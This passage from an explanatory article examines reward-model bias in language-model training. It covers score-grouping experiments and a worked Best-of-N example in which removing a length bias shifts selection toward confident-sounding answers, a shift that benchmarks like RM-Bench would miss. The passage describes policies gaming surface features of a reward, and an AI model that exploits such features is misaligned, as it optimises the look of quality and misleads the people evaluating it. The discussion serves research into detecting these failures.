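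In a second set of experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues used popular reward models without an added bias. They trained policies on unlabelled prompts and tested them on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. Policies trained on grouped scores never did significantly worse than those trained on raw scores, and often did much better. This is stronger evidence that arbitrary score gaps affect real training.

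However, most answers on these tests are either right or wrong, which suits a method that sorts answers into a few levels. In creative writing, small differences in quality may be real, and grouping answers could remove the only useful signal. "Never significantly worse" also doesn't rule out small losses that the experiments couldn't detect.

The results don't yet support choosing between reward models by specificity. The four models that Viswanathan and colleagues measured on the Ties subset had specificities too similar to show whether higher specificity leads to better policies.

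### When one correction strengthens another bias

A reward model can also improve on one slice while the policy trained on it gets worse in a way the slice doesn't measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one surface feature can shift optimisation to another.

A simple model shows how this can happen in Best-of-N. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality, its length and half of how confident it sounds, and that the three vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. At N = 16, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each feature contributes to that rise according to its weight, so the chosen answer differs from an average one by these amounts:

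| Reward model | Quality | Length | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.18 | +1.18 | +0.59 |
| Length removed | +1.58 | 0 | +0.79 |
| Length removed, weight on quality halved | +1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |

Removing length from the reward increases the shift toward a confident tone by a third, though the reward model gives confidence no more weight than before. This happens because length no longer affects which answer is chosen, so the other features have more influence. In the second row, the correction is still worthwhile because quality also rises. In the third, the correction has made the model worse at scoring quality, so the chosen answers are only slightly better than the original ones but sound much more confident. Both corrected models would get a perfect result on a test of length bias.

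The effect of removing a feature from the reward depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N applies the same amount of selection whatever the reward model favours, so removing one feature strengthens selection for the others. In reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting policy, removing length could leave the shift toward confidence unchanged. If the developer then weakens the penalty to recover the lost improvement in reward, the shift toward confidence will grow.

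RM-Bench would miss a substitution of this kind because it varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge other biases. One reward model they examined strongly preferred code without any explanation, and they suspect that some models favour stock phrases such as "think step by step".

A developer who corrects a reward model for length should therefore compare the answers it selects before and after the correction. Automatically counting other features, such as hedging, lists and stock phrases, would reveal some cases where one of them has replaced length. People would still need to judge whether the new answers are better, because nobody can list every feature a policy might learn to exploit.
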